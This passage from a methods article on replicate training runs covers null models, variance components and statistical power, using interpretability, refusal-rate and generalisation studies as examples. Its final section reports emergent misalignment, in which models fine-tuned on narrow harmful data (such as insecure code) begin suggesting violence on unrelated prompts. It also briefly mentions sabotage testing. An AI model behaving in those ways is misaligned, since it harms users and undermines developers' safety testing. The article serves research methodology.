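The shuffling also treats the runs in a group as interchangeable, although students of the same teacher learned from the same numbers across all the settings. If one set of numbers favours an animal, it can produce many exceedances at once, so the true 95th percentiles are probably higher than those in the table. This hardly matters for a count of 5,806 against a threshold of 258, but it matters more in the weakest cases, such as a preference for pigs in the third row, with 77 exceedances against a threshold of 45. The count for lions,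 98 against a threshold of 100, was not significant even without this problem.

### Untrained networks

A network with the same architecture but random parameters is a null model that takes much less compute. Such networks need no training, so researchers can make a hundred of them for a large model. They mostly use these networks to test claims about what a model has learned internally.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Methods for interpreting neural networks can fail in a similar way, by finding plausible explanations in networks that have learned nothing. The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to B randomised networks and calculate

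p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high)/(B + 1).

The added 1 counts the trained network itself and keeps p from being zero. With 20 randomised networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

One test used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some information from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but none of the layers did significantly better than those of 100 randomly reinitialised copies. A random network's activations still depend on the words in the review, and the probe itself can learn which words are positive. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies.

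What a null model tests depends on which parts of the network are randomised. When probes had to predict the coordinates of places from their names, the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The last layers of the trained model, a small version of Pythia, scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so the trained layers add something to the embeddings. Randomising the whole network would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned any geography.

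The metric matters as much here as it does in ecology. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features. Another language model describes each feature, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In larger Pythia models, these scores were similar for trained networks and several kinds of random ones. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

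Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The description score misses this difference because a good description of a feature active on the word *river* scores as well as a good description of a more abstract feature. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders from a trained model did significantly better than those from a random model on most other metrics, but only slightly better on the description score. Ordinary probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so most of their accuracy did not require a trained model.

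A metric can also wrongly rank an untrained network above a trained one. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared image networks with activity in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. Averaged over five seeds, the correlation with the brain data was 0.053 for untrained networks and 0.022 for trained ones. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced most of this lead to a response pattern common to all the images, which the original analysis had left in the brain data. Removing this pattern cut the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset, none of 28 versions of the analysis favoured the untrained networks under the usual normalisation. More seeds could not have revealed the problem, because every run went through the same analysis.

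Even with a good metric, an untrained network is a weak null. It removes everything that training does, much as the unconstrained model in ecology removes all differences between species. Outperforming this null shows that some kind of training matters, but training on almost any text might have the same effect. To connect an internal feature to particular data, researchers need a control run trained without those data.

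Starting values can also spoil the comparison. Leutenegger's untrained networks had the same initialisation as the networks trained by two of the four methods. The other two methods started from parameters that varied about 2.4 times as much, so any difference between their networks and the untrained ones could come from the starting values instead of the training.

The tests on BERT also compared a hundred random networks with only one trained network. They show that the released model differs from random networks in its middle layers, but a small p-value does not show that other copies trained in the same way would differ too. The 25 MultiBERTs could be used to test this.

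### Randomly chosen parts of a model

Researchers often test whether certain parts of a model perform a task by removing them and checking whether performance falls. The null is to remove other parts chosen at random. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, applied this null to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Xu trained a small model six times, each with a different seed, to recall a code word from earlier in a text. In one run, removing four heads from the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect.

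This control keeps the layer and the number of heads the same, so it rules out the possibility that any four heads in that layer would have mattered as much. However, it does not match the heads on activity. Xu's method selects heads whose output varies a lot with the text, and removing such heads might damage many tasks. A stricter null would choose at random among equally active heads. It would also need many draws, because by the formula above a single random set can never give a p-value below 0.5. The 12 other heads in the first layer give 495 possible sets of four.

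The lack of an effect also doesn't prove that the random heads do nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Removing only one of them doesn't change the output, although both carry the signal.

All six of Xu's runs learned to recall the code word, but each used different heads, so a list of the four heads describes only one of the six models. The same recipe would fall in different columns of the two-by-two table depending on whether a researcher measured the ability, which is consistent across runs, or its location, which varies.

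## Dividing variation among data, training run and fine-tuning

Chance affects pretraining, fine-tuning and the answers a tester samples. Researchers can separate these sources of variation from one another, and from the effect of the data, with a nested design. They pretrain several models with each recipe, fine-tune each pretrained model several times, and test every resulting model repeatedly.

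### The nested model

The usual statistical model for such data has one term for each level:

score = overall mean + recipe effect + run effect + fine-tuning effect + measurement noise.

The run effect is the difference between one pretraining run and the average for its recipe. The fine-tuning effect is the difference between one fine-tuned model and the average of all models that could be fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Suppose models invent sources in 10% of their answers on average. One recipe averages 3 points higher, one pretraining run with that recipe is 2 points below the recipe's average, and fine-tuning that run's model once adds 1 point. The fine-tuned model's true rate is 12%, but a test with a limited number of answers might give 12.4%.

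If the effects are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = V(recipe) + V(run) + V(fine-tuning) + V(noise).

Each term on the right is a variance component. Standard deviations do not add this way. If pretraining runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and fine-tuning adds variation with a standard deviation of 4 points, the finished models vary with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points.

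An experiment can measure variation only from the steps it repeats. Repeating a whole recipe measures the sum of the run and fine-tuning components, plus noise, while fine-tuning one pretrained model several times measures only the fine-tuning component. The Greek reasoning study took the second approach, so even its wide spread of scores leaves out any variation between pretraining runs.

### The intraclass correlation

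With a single recipe, the recipe effect is the same for every model and drops out. The intraclass correlation is then the share of the remaining variance that comes from the pretraining run:

V(run)/(V(run) + V(within)),

where V(within) is the variance among models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. It includes measurement noise unless the researchers estimate the noise separately. The intraclass correlation is also the expected correlation between the scores of two such models. It is 0 if the pretraining run makes no difference and 1 if nothing else does.

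Suppose a company pretrains three models, fine-tunes each of them three times, and measures how often the results invent sources:

| Pretrained model | First fine-tuning | Second | Third | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| B | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| C | 8% | 10% | 12% | 10% |

The variance of the three means is 4, and the variance within each row is also 4. Each mean covers only three fine-tuning runs, so the variance of the means includes some fine-tuning variation, on average 4/3. Subtracting this leaves 2.67 for the pretraining run, and its share of the total is 2.67/(2.67 + 4), or 40%. Without the subtraction, its share would seem to be half.

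The same correction works for any number n of fine-tuning runs per pretrained model. The F statistic is n times the variance of the means, divided by the variance within rows, and should be about 1 if the pretraining run has no effect. The estimate of V(run) is V(within) × (F − 1)/n. Putting this into the definition and cancelling V(within) gives

intraclass correlation = (F − 1)/(F − 1 + n).

In the example, F is 3 × 4/4 = 3, so the formula gives 2/5, or 40% again. If F is below 1, the result is negative, and researchers usually treat it as zero.

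Three pretrained models are too few for a useful estimate. The usual 95% interval around the 40% extends from 0 to about 97%, and an F of 3 or more would occur 12.5% of the time even if all three models were equally good starting points. More fine-tuning runs would help little, because the main uncertainty is how much pretrained models differ, and the company has only three.

### 278 pretraining runs of one recipe

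Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park applied this method in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, the study of 278 small models mentioned earlier. The training text referred to 5,175 cities only by codes. It stated geometric relations, such as the distance between two cities, but never the position of a real city, so a model had to infer the map from these relations. The runs differed only in their initialisation and data order, which Yang and Park also varied separately in a smaller experiment.

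They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. In each fine-tuning example, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. The test mixed cities from the two groups, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. The final pretraining losses of all 278 models lay within a 5% band, but each model's best accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. On new examples like those used in fine-tuning, the median model reached 0.89, and models that failed the mixed test did as well as those that passed it.

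Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of success. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored at least 0.30 on the mixed test, about as many as expected by chance. To remove the remaining differences in loss, Yang and Park fine-tuned each of 266 runs from the point where it first reached the same loss as the others. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with that of the finished models, so the differences between runs had largely formed by that point.

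### The null band

A score such as 0.15 has to be compared with what a model could score without knowing how the two groups of cities lie relative to each other. Random guessing gives 0.06, because 20 of the 360 possible degrees count as correct. Always giving the most common angle gives 0.10. For a stricter comparison, Yang and Park pretrained control models on text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. Thirty fine-tuning runs from these models scored between 0.05 and 0.20.

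Yang and Park set the upper limit of the null band at 0.205, just above all three baselines, and counted a model as generalising only if it exceeded this limit. Of the 278 models, 216 failed, 47 scored between 0.205 and 0.30, and 15 scored 0.30 or more. With only the two guessing baselines and no control runs, the limit would have been about half as high, and some models that had never seen the two groups together would have passed.

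### Two estimates of the share

To compare the two stages of training, Yang and Park first fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, with a different order of the examples each time. They chose the seven to cover the whole range of outcomes. They later repeated the experiment with 43 models drawn at random and ten fine-tuning runs each. The F values give the shares directly:

| | Seven chosen models | 43 random models |
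|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning runs per model (n) | 14 | 10 |
| F | 125 | 28.9 |
| (F − 1)/(F − 1 + n) | 124/138 | 27.9/37.9 |
| Share from the pretraining run | 89.9% | 73.6% |

The first share is larger because the seven models were chosen to include extreme cases. Seven models drawn at random would be expected to include five or six failures, one model scoring between 0.205 and 0.30, and usually none above 0.30. The chosen seven included two of the rare good models and only two failures. Their median scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.036 between the random models. This selection made the variance between pretraining runs about 12 times as large.

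The choice also increased the variance within runs, to about four times that in the random sample. The variance between runs increased by more, so the share from pretraining still rose. Three of the seven models were close to the limit of the null band, and these were the most sensitive to fine-tuning. One of them scored from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the fine-tuning run, while the scores of the two failures never varied by more than 0.05.

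The right figure for how much the pretraining run matters in this recipe is 74%, with a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 82% based on 43 models. This is an average over models that respond very differently to fine-tuning, although the formula assumes the same spread within every pretraining run. Someone with a model near the limit would learn much more from repeating the fine-tuning than the 74% suggests.

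The share also counts every stable difference between runs, including differences between runs that fail to generalise. For example, a model that always gives the most common angle will reliably score higher than one that guesses at random, although neither generalises. Since most of a random sample falls inside the null band, some of the 74% probably reflects such differences.

The intraclass correlation also matters for the null band itself. Of the 30 control runs, 25 came from only five pretrained models, each fine-tuned five times. Yang and Park calculate that fewer than 10% of control runs would exceed the limit, but this treats all 30 as independent. For m runs per pretrained model, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average is

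total runs/(1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation).

If the correlation among the control runs is also 0.74, those 25 runs provide only about as much information as six independent runs. The true rate could therefore be well above 10%, and some of the 47 models just above the limit may be no better than the controls. The 15 models that scored at least 0.30 are much more likely to be better than the controls, because the highest control run reached only 0.20.

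### Refusals in 150 models

Chang and colleagues used all the levels of the nested design. They gave each of DataDecide's billion-parameter models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. With 25 data recipes and three pretraining runs per recipe, this produced 150 models. Each model answered each of the same 3,212 prompts 20 times, and an automatic classifier labelled every answer as a refusal or not. Each model therefore has a refusal rate for every prompt as well as an overall rate.

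To see whether two models refuse the same prompts, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of refusal rates:

| What the two models share | Number of pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 75 | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 300 | 0.811 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The same order appeared in all 25 recipes, and the correlations for the two kinds of pair in the first two rows did not overlap. This result contradicted Chang and colleagues' prediction, made before the experiment, that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

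Models trained again with the same pretraining seed agreed only slightly more than models with different seeds, so a shared seed does not explain the 0.984.

### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Twenty answers per prompt give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate. Even two identical models would get somewhat different estimates, and the correlation between those estimates would fall below 1. Without a correction, this noise would look like disagreement between the models.

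The reliability of a set of measurements is the share of its variance that comes from real differences, here between prompts, and not from noise. Noise increases the variance of each model's measured rates, but it does not affect how the two models vary together, because the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other. The measured correlation is therefore too low by a factor that depends on the two reliabilities, ρ₁ and ρ₂. Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to undo this:

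corrected correlation = measured correlation/√(ρ₁ρ₂).

To estimate a model's reliability, Chang and colleagues divided its 20 answers per prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the refusal rates from the two halves. This gives the reliability of ten answers, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts a correlation of h between halves into the reliability of all 20:

ρ = 2h/(1 + h).

The 12 models studied first had an average reliability of about 0.945, which corresponds to h = 0.896. The measured correlations were 0.930 within a pretraining run and 0.767 across runs. Dividing them by 0.945 gives 0.984 within a run and about 0.811 across runs.

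The correction would be much larger with fewer answers per prompt. With only one, reliability would be about 0.46, so two copies of the same model would correlate at only about 0.46. A researcher who did not correct for this might conclude that the copies behave very differently.

Chang and colleagues checked the correction on models that should be almost identical. They repeated the safety training of all 12 models with the same seeds, changing only how the computation was split among processors. The correlation between the old and new versions was 0.945 as measured and 0.9999 after correction. Corrected values for individual pairs went as high as 1.004. They can exceed 1, the maximum for a true correlation, because the reliabilities used in the correction are estimates.

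The correction removes only random noise. If the classifier mislabels a certain style of answer, and two models from the same pretraining run share that style, the error will make them look more alike than they are. To check for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The correlation within a run exceeded the correlation across runs by 0.156 with their labels and by 0.203 with the classifier's labels for the same answers. The 95% interval for the hand-labelled gap is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but it is above zero, which suggests that classifier error alone does not explain the gap.

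### Why the overall rate gives a different ranking

Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the overall refusal rate to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety training examples.

This is compatible with the results for individual prompts, where the pretraining run mattered more than the data, because a correlation ignores the overall level. An invented example with four prompts shows this:

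| Refusal rate | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Prompt 2 | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Prompt 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Prompt 4 | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Overall | 40% | 50% | 40% |

Models A and B have a correlation of 1, although B refuses 10 points more often. Models A and C have the same overall refusal rate, but their correlation is only 0.6.

The three correlations can be turned into variance components for the pattern across prompts. Suppose each model's pattern is the sum of a part common to all 150 models and separate parts from its data, its pretraining run and its safety training. The correlation between two models is then the share of the variance that they have in common. The common part accounts for 0.779, the data for 0.811 − 0.779 = 0.032, the pretraining run for 0.984 − 0.811 = 0.173, and the order of the safety training for the last 0.016.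 Leaving out the common part and rescaling the rest makes the two measures comparable:

| Source of difference | Overall refusal rate | Pattern across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 14% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 78% |
| Order of safety training | 19% | 7% |

An effect that raises refusal on some prompts and lowers it on others mostly cancels out in the overall rate. Judging by the variation between prompts in one of the 25 recipes, a pretraining run typically moves the refusal rate on a single prompt up or down by about 14 points, beyond any change in the overall rate. If these movements were independent, averaging over 3,212 prompts would reduce them to about 0.25 points (14/√3,212). Jordan's image classifiers had nearly equal accuracy for the same reason.

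The overall rate in fact varies between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so runs must also differ in their general tendency to refuse. The standard deviation due to the data is roughly 6 points on a single prompt and 3.5 points overall. The data therefore affects individual prompts less than the pretraining run does, but its effect is more uniform across prompts, so less of it cancels out in the overall rate.

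### How far the shares carry over

The ranking for the overall rate is much less certain than the ranking for the pattern. With only 25 recipes, the 95% interval is 12% to 70% for the data's share and 16% to 59% for the pretraining run's share. The shares also depend on how one measures refusal. The data accounted for 23% and the pretraining run for 49% with a second classifier, and for 12% and 72% on refusals of harmless requests. The correlations, however, kept the same order with both classifiers and on harmless requests.

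A variance component describes only the variation that the researchers included. The 19% for safety training comes from reordering one fixed set of examples, so it does not mean that safety training matters little. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from different public sources. Two models from the same pretraining run, one trained on each set of examples, had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for two pretraining runs with the same safety data. Changing the safety data therefore had a larger effect on which prompts the models refused than repeating pretraining did.

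The shares of variance can also differ between metrics for the same set of models. *GSLM2* (2026) divides the variance of speech models that have two parts, an encoder that turns sound into units and a language model that learns from those units. Pretraining the encoder accounted for about 67% of the variance on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, but 98% on a test of telling real words from invented ones. The calculation assumes that the two parts do not interact, so a language model seed that raises the score with one encoder would raise it equally with every other. Such an assumption can fail, as in the geography study, where the same change of fine-tuning seed mattered much more for the three sensitive pretrained models than for the others.

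The amount of training data can also change the result. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares how the training seed and compression, a deliberate design choice, affect the fairness of speech models. With 460 hours of speech, the seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons, but with 960 hours it did so in only six. The standard deviation between seeds rose by 37% from 100 to 460 hours, however, so more data does not always reduce the effect of the seed. A share of variation estimated in one experiment is a reasonable first guess for a similar one, but researchers who change the data, the metric or the training stage should estimate it again.

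### From variance components to a standard error

The components also show how precisely a few models represent their recipe. With r pretraining runs and k fine-tuning runs for each, the standard error of the recipe's average is

√(V(run)/r + V(fine-tuning)/(rk)).

Measurement noise would add a third term, but in the refusal study it was only 0.15 points, because each overall rate averages more than 64,000 answers. The standard deviations were 2.7 points for the pretraining run and 2.1 for the safety training. Chang and colleagues give these standard errors:

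| Pretraining runs | Safety training runs for each | Models in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 points |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.93 points |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.43 points |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.99 points |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 1.69 points |

A single model's refusal rate typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.44 points, about as much as the recipes differ from one another (3.5 points). Averaging three pretraining runs reduces this error to 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points. The standard error of the difference between two recipes is √2 times as large, which is 4.9 points with one model per recipe and 2.8 points with three.

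Two models from separate pretraining runs represent the recipe better than four from the same run, because repeating the safety training doesn't change the effect of the pretraining run. With only one pretraining run, the standard error cannot fall below 2.7 points, however many times the researchers repeat the safety training.

Repeating the later stage can still be worthwhile because it is so much cheaper. In this study, one pretraining run took about 745 hours of processor time and one round of safety training about 30. Going from one round to four for each of three pretrained models adds about 12% to the total computing time and lowers the standard error from 1.99 to 1.69 points. With one round each, the same precision would take more than four pretraining runs. For a fixed budget, the best number of later runs per pretraining run is

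√((V(fine-tuning)/V(run)) × (cost of pretraining/cost of fine-tuning)),

which is about four here. The number would be larger for models whose pretraining costs hundreds of times as much as their fine-tuning, but the limit set by the run effect would stay the same.

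## How many runs a claim needs

The company in the opening example needs no replicate runs to report that its model invents sources in 12% of its answers. This is a statement about one model, and more test questions are enough to make it precise. Replicate runs become necessary when a claim involves the recipe, and their number depends on what the company wants to say:

- Two recipes differ on average, for example because one leads to fewer invented sources.
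- One model is unusual for its recipe, for example because it invents far more sources than its replicates.
- A recipe sometimes produces a behaviour, even if most runs do not show it.

### Comparing the averages of two recipes

Suppose a researcher trains n models with each of two recipes, and single runs of either recipe vary with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). It is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that threshold in 90% of experiments, the true difference Δ must be another 1.28 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed value falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean 10% of the time. Setting Δ equal to the sum of the two and solving for n gives the number of runs per recipe:

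n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ².

Here z₁ = 1.96 sets the Type I error rate at 5%, and z₂ = 1.28 sets the Type II error rate at 10%. With these values, n is about 21σ²/Δ². If the company's runs have a standard deviation of 3 points and it wants to detect a difference of 5 points, it needs 21 × 9/25 ≈ 7.6 runs per recipe, which rounds up to eight. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

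Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this formula to their Greek reasoning models, whose scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three seeds. Their largest difference between two single runs was 6.3 points, and confirming an effect of that size would take about 11 runs per recipe. An effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could afford neither. Solving the formula for Δ shows what smaller experiments can detect:

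| Runs per recipe | Smallest difference detected 90% of the time | With σ = 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6σ | 20.2 points |
| 3 | 2.6σ | 11.6 points |
| 5 | 2.0σ | 9.0 points |
| 10 | 1.4σ | 6.4 points |
| 20 | 1.0σ | 4.5 points |
| 40 | 0.7σ | 3.2 points |

The table treats σ as known, but three runs estimate it poorly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their σ. At the lower end, three runs per recipe would be enough to detect the 6.3-point effect, and at the upper end it would take about 406. A pilot with three seeds can therefore show that single runs are unreliable, but it cannot determine how many runs the full experiment needs.

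### What the Greek reruns overturned

Before the reruns, Kirouane and Petrocheilos attributed differences in accuracy to better training examples, better versions of the dataset and a changed training schedule. When accuracy failed to improve, they spent several weeks building five more datasets. The 7.7-point spread between the reruns was larger than any difference they had been explaining, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

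Kirouane and Petrocheilos also tested data selection directly by training one model on 15,607 examples chosen for well-structured reasoning and another on the same number chosen at random. They predicted that selection would add more than 2 points, but the models scored 69.5 and 69.0. Their conclusion that data selection does nothing is too strong. With one run per condition and a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more, so selection could still have the predicted benefit.

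The share of answers without the requested final line varied widely between seeds, but other behaviours barely changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, with median reasoning lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words. The original model never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 answers, and its median length was 1,010 words. Changes this large are visible in a single run. Length is better evidence of stability than language, because the share of Greek was at its maximum and had little room to vary.

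One effect on accuracy held up when more runs were compared. Some recipes used only examples with written-out reasoning, while others added a second phase of ordinary conversations without it. Comparing one run of each gave the 6.3-point difference, which could have been chance. But across the whole project, the six reasoning-only runs averaged 73.6 and the nine two-phase runs averaged 66.7. Of the 5,005 ways to split fifteen runs into groups of six and nine, only about four give a difference this large (p = 0.0008).

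These fifteen runs used different versions of the dataset as well as different recipes, so they are not replicates of two recipes. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos shuffled the labels only among runs with the same version, 16 arrangements were possible and the real one ranked second, for a p-value of 0.125. In a model from another family, with one run per recipe, the order was reversed. The effect is therefore probably real for the first model family, but it needs a balanced repeat.

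### Comparing one model with its replicates

A test that shuffles runs between recipes makes no assumption about how their scores vary, but it can't give a very small p-value with few runs. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every run of one recipe beats every run of the other, the p-value is 1/20 if the researcher predicted the direction and 1/10 otherwise. With four runs per recipe, there are 70 ways to divide them, and the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.029.

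The limit is stricter for a claim that one model is unusual. As in the test against randomised networks, comparing the model with n replicates can give no p-value smaller than

1/(n + 1).

A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 replicates, or 39 if an unusually low score also counts. An ecologist can reach 0.001 in seconds by drawing 1,000 randomised matrices.

The researcher must also choose the model before seeing how it compares with the others. One of any twenty models will have the highest score, so picking it out afterwards doesn't show that it differs from the rest by more than chance. A model that a company has already released is a fair choice, and so is one whose training loss rose suddenly.

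Assuming that scores follow a normal distribution gives a test more power. In the earlier example, the model that invented sources in 45% of its answers was about eight standard deviations above its ten replicates. The p-value is 1/11, or 0.09, by rank alone, but far below 0.001 under the normal assumption. The smaller p-value is more sensible for a model this far from the rest, because the rank test ignores the size of the gap. With fewer replicates, the result depends more on the assumption. Three replicates require a gap of about five standard deviations for p < 0.05, and ten require about 2.4.

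The assumption that scores are normally distributed fails when runs form separate groups, as they did when some of Qin and colleagues' models learned the correct grammatical rule and others learned a simpler one. The Greek scores may be another example. Two are close together and one is much lower, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that the training recipe fails about one time in three. If so, it would be useful to estimate how often it fails.

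### Behaviours that appear in only some runs

One run is enough to show that a recipe can produce a behaviour, if the test measured it correctly. Showing that a recipe does not produce it is much harder. If a share q of runs have the behaviour, the chance that none of n runs has it is (1 − q)ⁿ.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, 15 of the 278 models trained with the same recipe, or 5.4%, generalised well. Someone who trained only three models would have had an 85% chance of seeing none that did, and would then probably have concluded that the recipe cannot produce one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need about 54 runs.

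| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance that 3 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 5.4% | 85% | 57% | 54 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on a behaviour's frequency when no run has shown it. After three clean runs, the 95% upper limit is 63%, and after ten it is 26%. When the number of runs, n, is larger, the limit is close to 3/n. A developer who finds no sabotage in three models therefore has little evidence that the recipe is safe, although testing may show that those three models are safe.

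### Error bars over test questions

Published comparisons of two language models often report a confidence interval from a bootstrap over the test questions. The bootstrap draws many new sets of questions from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the models for each set. The models stay the same throughout, so the interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

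Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, show how misleading this can be. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to look at an image and pick the one true statement out of three. With the seed they used for the competition, increasing the training data from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate from 4.9% to 3.9%. The 95% interval for the reduction, 0.1 to 2.0 points, excluded zero. They then trained again at every data size with three new seeds:

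| Training examples | Error rate in the competition run | Error rates with three new seeds | Mean of the new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.9%, 3.9%, 4.1% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.3%, 4.1%, 3.7% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 3.8%, 4.4%, 4.0% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 3.8%, 4.5%, 3.9% | 4.07% |

The benefit of more data disappeared, as the four averages differ by 0.1 points, or one question in the 1,000-question test. Across twelve of the runs, the models answered 920 questions correctly every time, got 18 wrong every time, and varied on the other 62. The largest gap in the competition runs was only 14 questions, so changes in a few of these 62 could produce it.

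The reruns rule out the steady improvement that the single runs seemed to show, but data size could still have a small effect. The new runs varied by about 0.3 points, so by the formula above, three runs per size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more.

A study of a Korean model with 27 billion parameters found that the variation between runs can itself depend on the recipe. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned the model to write shorter answers with fewer lists, then tested whether this affected its caution on questions about social groups. The test questions were ambiguous, so the right response was that the answer is unknown. The original model nevertheless named someone in 18.6% of cases. Han trained three models on each of four versions of the training answers and measured the change in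 this rate:

| Training answers | Changes with three seeds (points) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original, long | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Original, cut short | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Rewritten in the new style, short | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Short, with hedges and clarifying questions kept | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |

Even the intervals over questions need care, because the 8,139 questions came from only 264 templates. Tests that treated the questions as independent found a significant increase in all three models trained on the new style. When Han resampled whole templates, the interval excluded zero for only one of the three models.

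The difference between the new style and the long originals is more convincing. All three models trained on the new style answered more often than the original model, and all three trained on the long answers answered less often. The two-sided permutation test gives p = 0.10, the lowest value possible with two groups of three. A t-test, which assumes normally distributed scores, gives about 0.001. Resampling templates gave an interval that excluded zero for each of the nine pairs of models. These results are good evidence that the form of the training answers matters, although the average difference of 2.34 points is a rough estimate.

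Han added the hedged version to find out whether the loss of hedges explained the effect. Its three runs differed so much that a researcher with only one of them could have reported a clear increase, a clear decrease or a small change. Their standard deviation was 2.1 points, against 0.46 for the new style and 0.12 for the long originals. When two recipes vary by different amounts, the sum of their variances replaces 2σ² in the formula. Detecting a 1-point difference would then take about three runs per recipe when comparing the new style with the long originals, but about 50 when comparing it with the hedged version. A σ estimated from a similar recipe can therefore be badly wrong, even with the same model and test.

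### Replication in research on emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to behave badly on unrelated prompts. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to suggest violence as a way to make money quickly. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical and financial advice, with reinforcement learning, and in many model families. These varied replications make it very unlikely that the effect is an accident of one run, but they don't show how much it varies when someone repeats the same fine-tuning.

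A benchmark published in November 2026 has the same gap. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 prompts. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls hardly became more misaligned, so the misalignment probably came from the harmful answers rather than from fine-tuning in general.

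The ranking of the eight models is less secure. Domingues and colleagues score each model from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour) and average the scores over the datasets. They compute intervals by resampling prompts, and by this standard all but one pair of adjacent models differ. They acknowledge that the intervals leave out variation between training runs, and say they used one seed because of the cost of computing.

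Averaging over 13 datasets reduces this variation but does not remove it. Suppose that repeating a fine-tuning run gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the runs were independent, a model's average would have a standard error of 0.05/√13, or 0.014, and two models would have to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be significant. The two most susceptible models, at 0.565 and 0.306, would still be clearly different. But four models lie between 0.197 and 0.236, and their order could easily change with new seeds. The score for a single model on a single dataset would be less certain still, because it comes from only one run.

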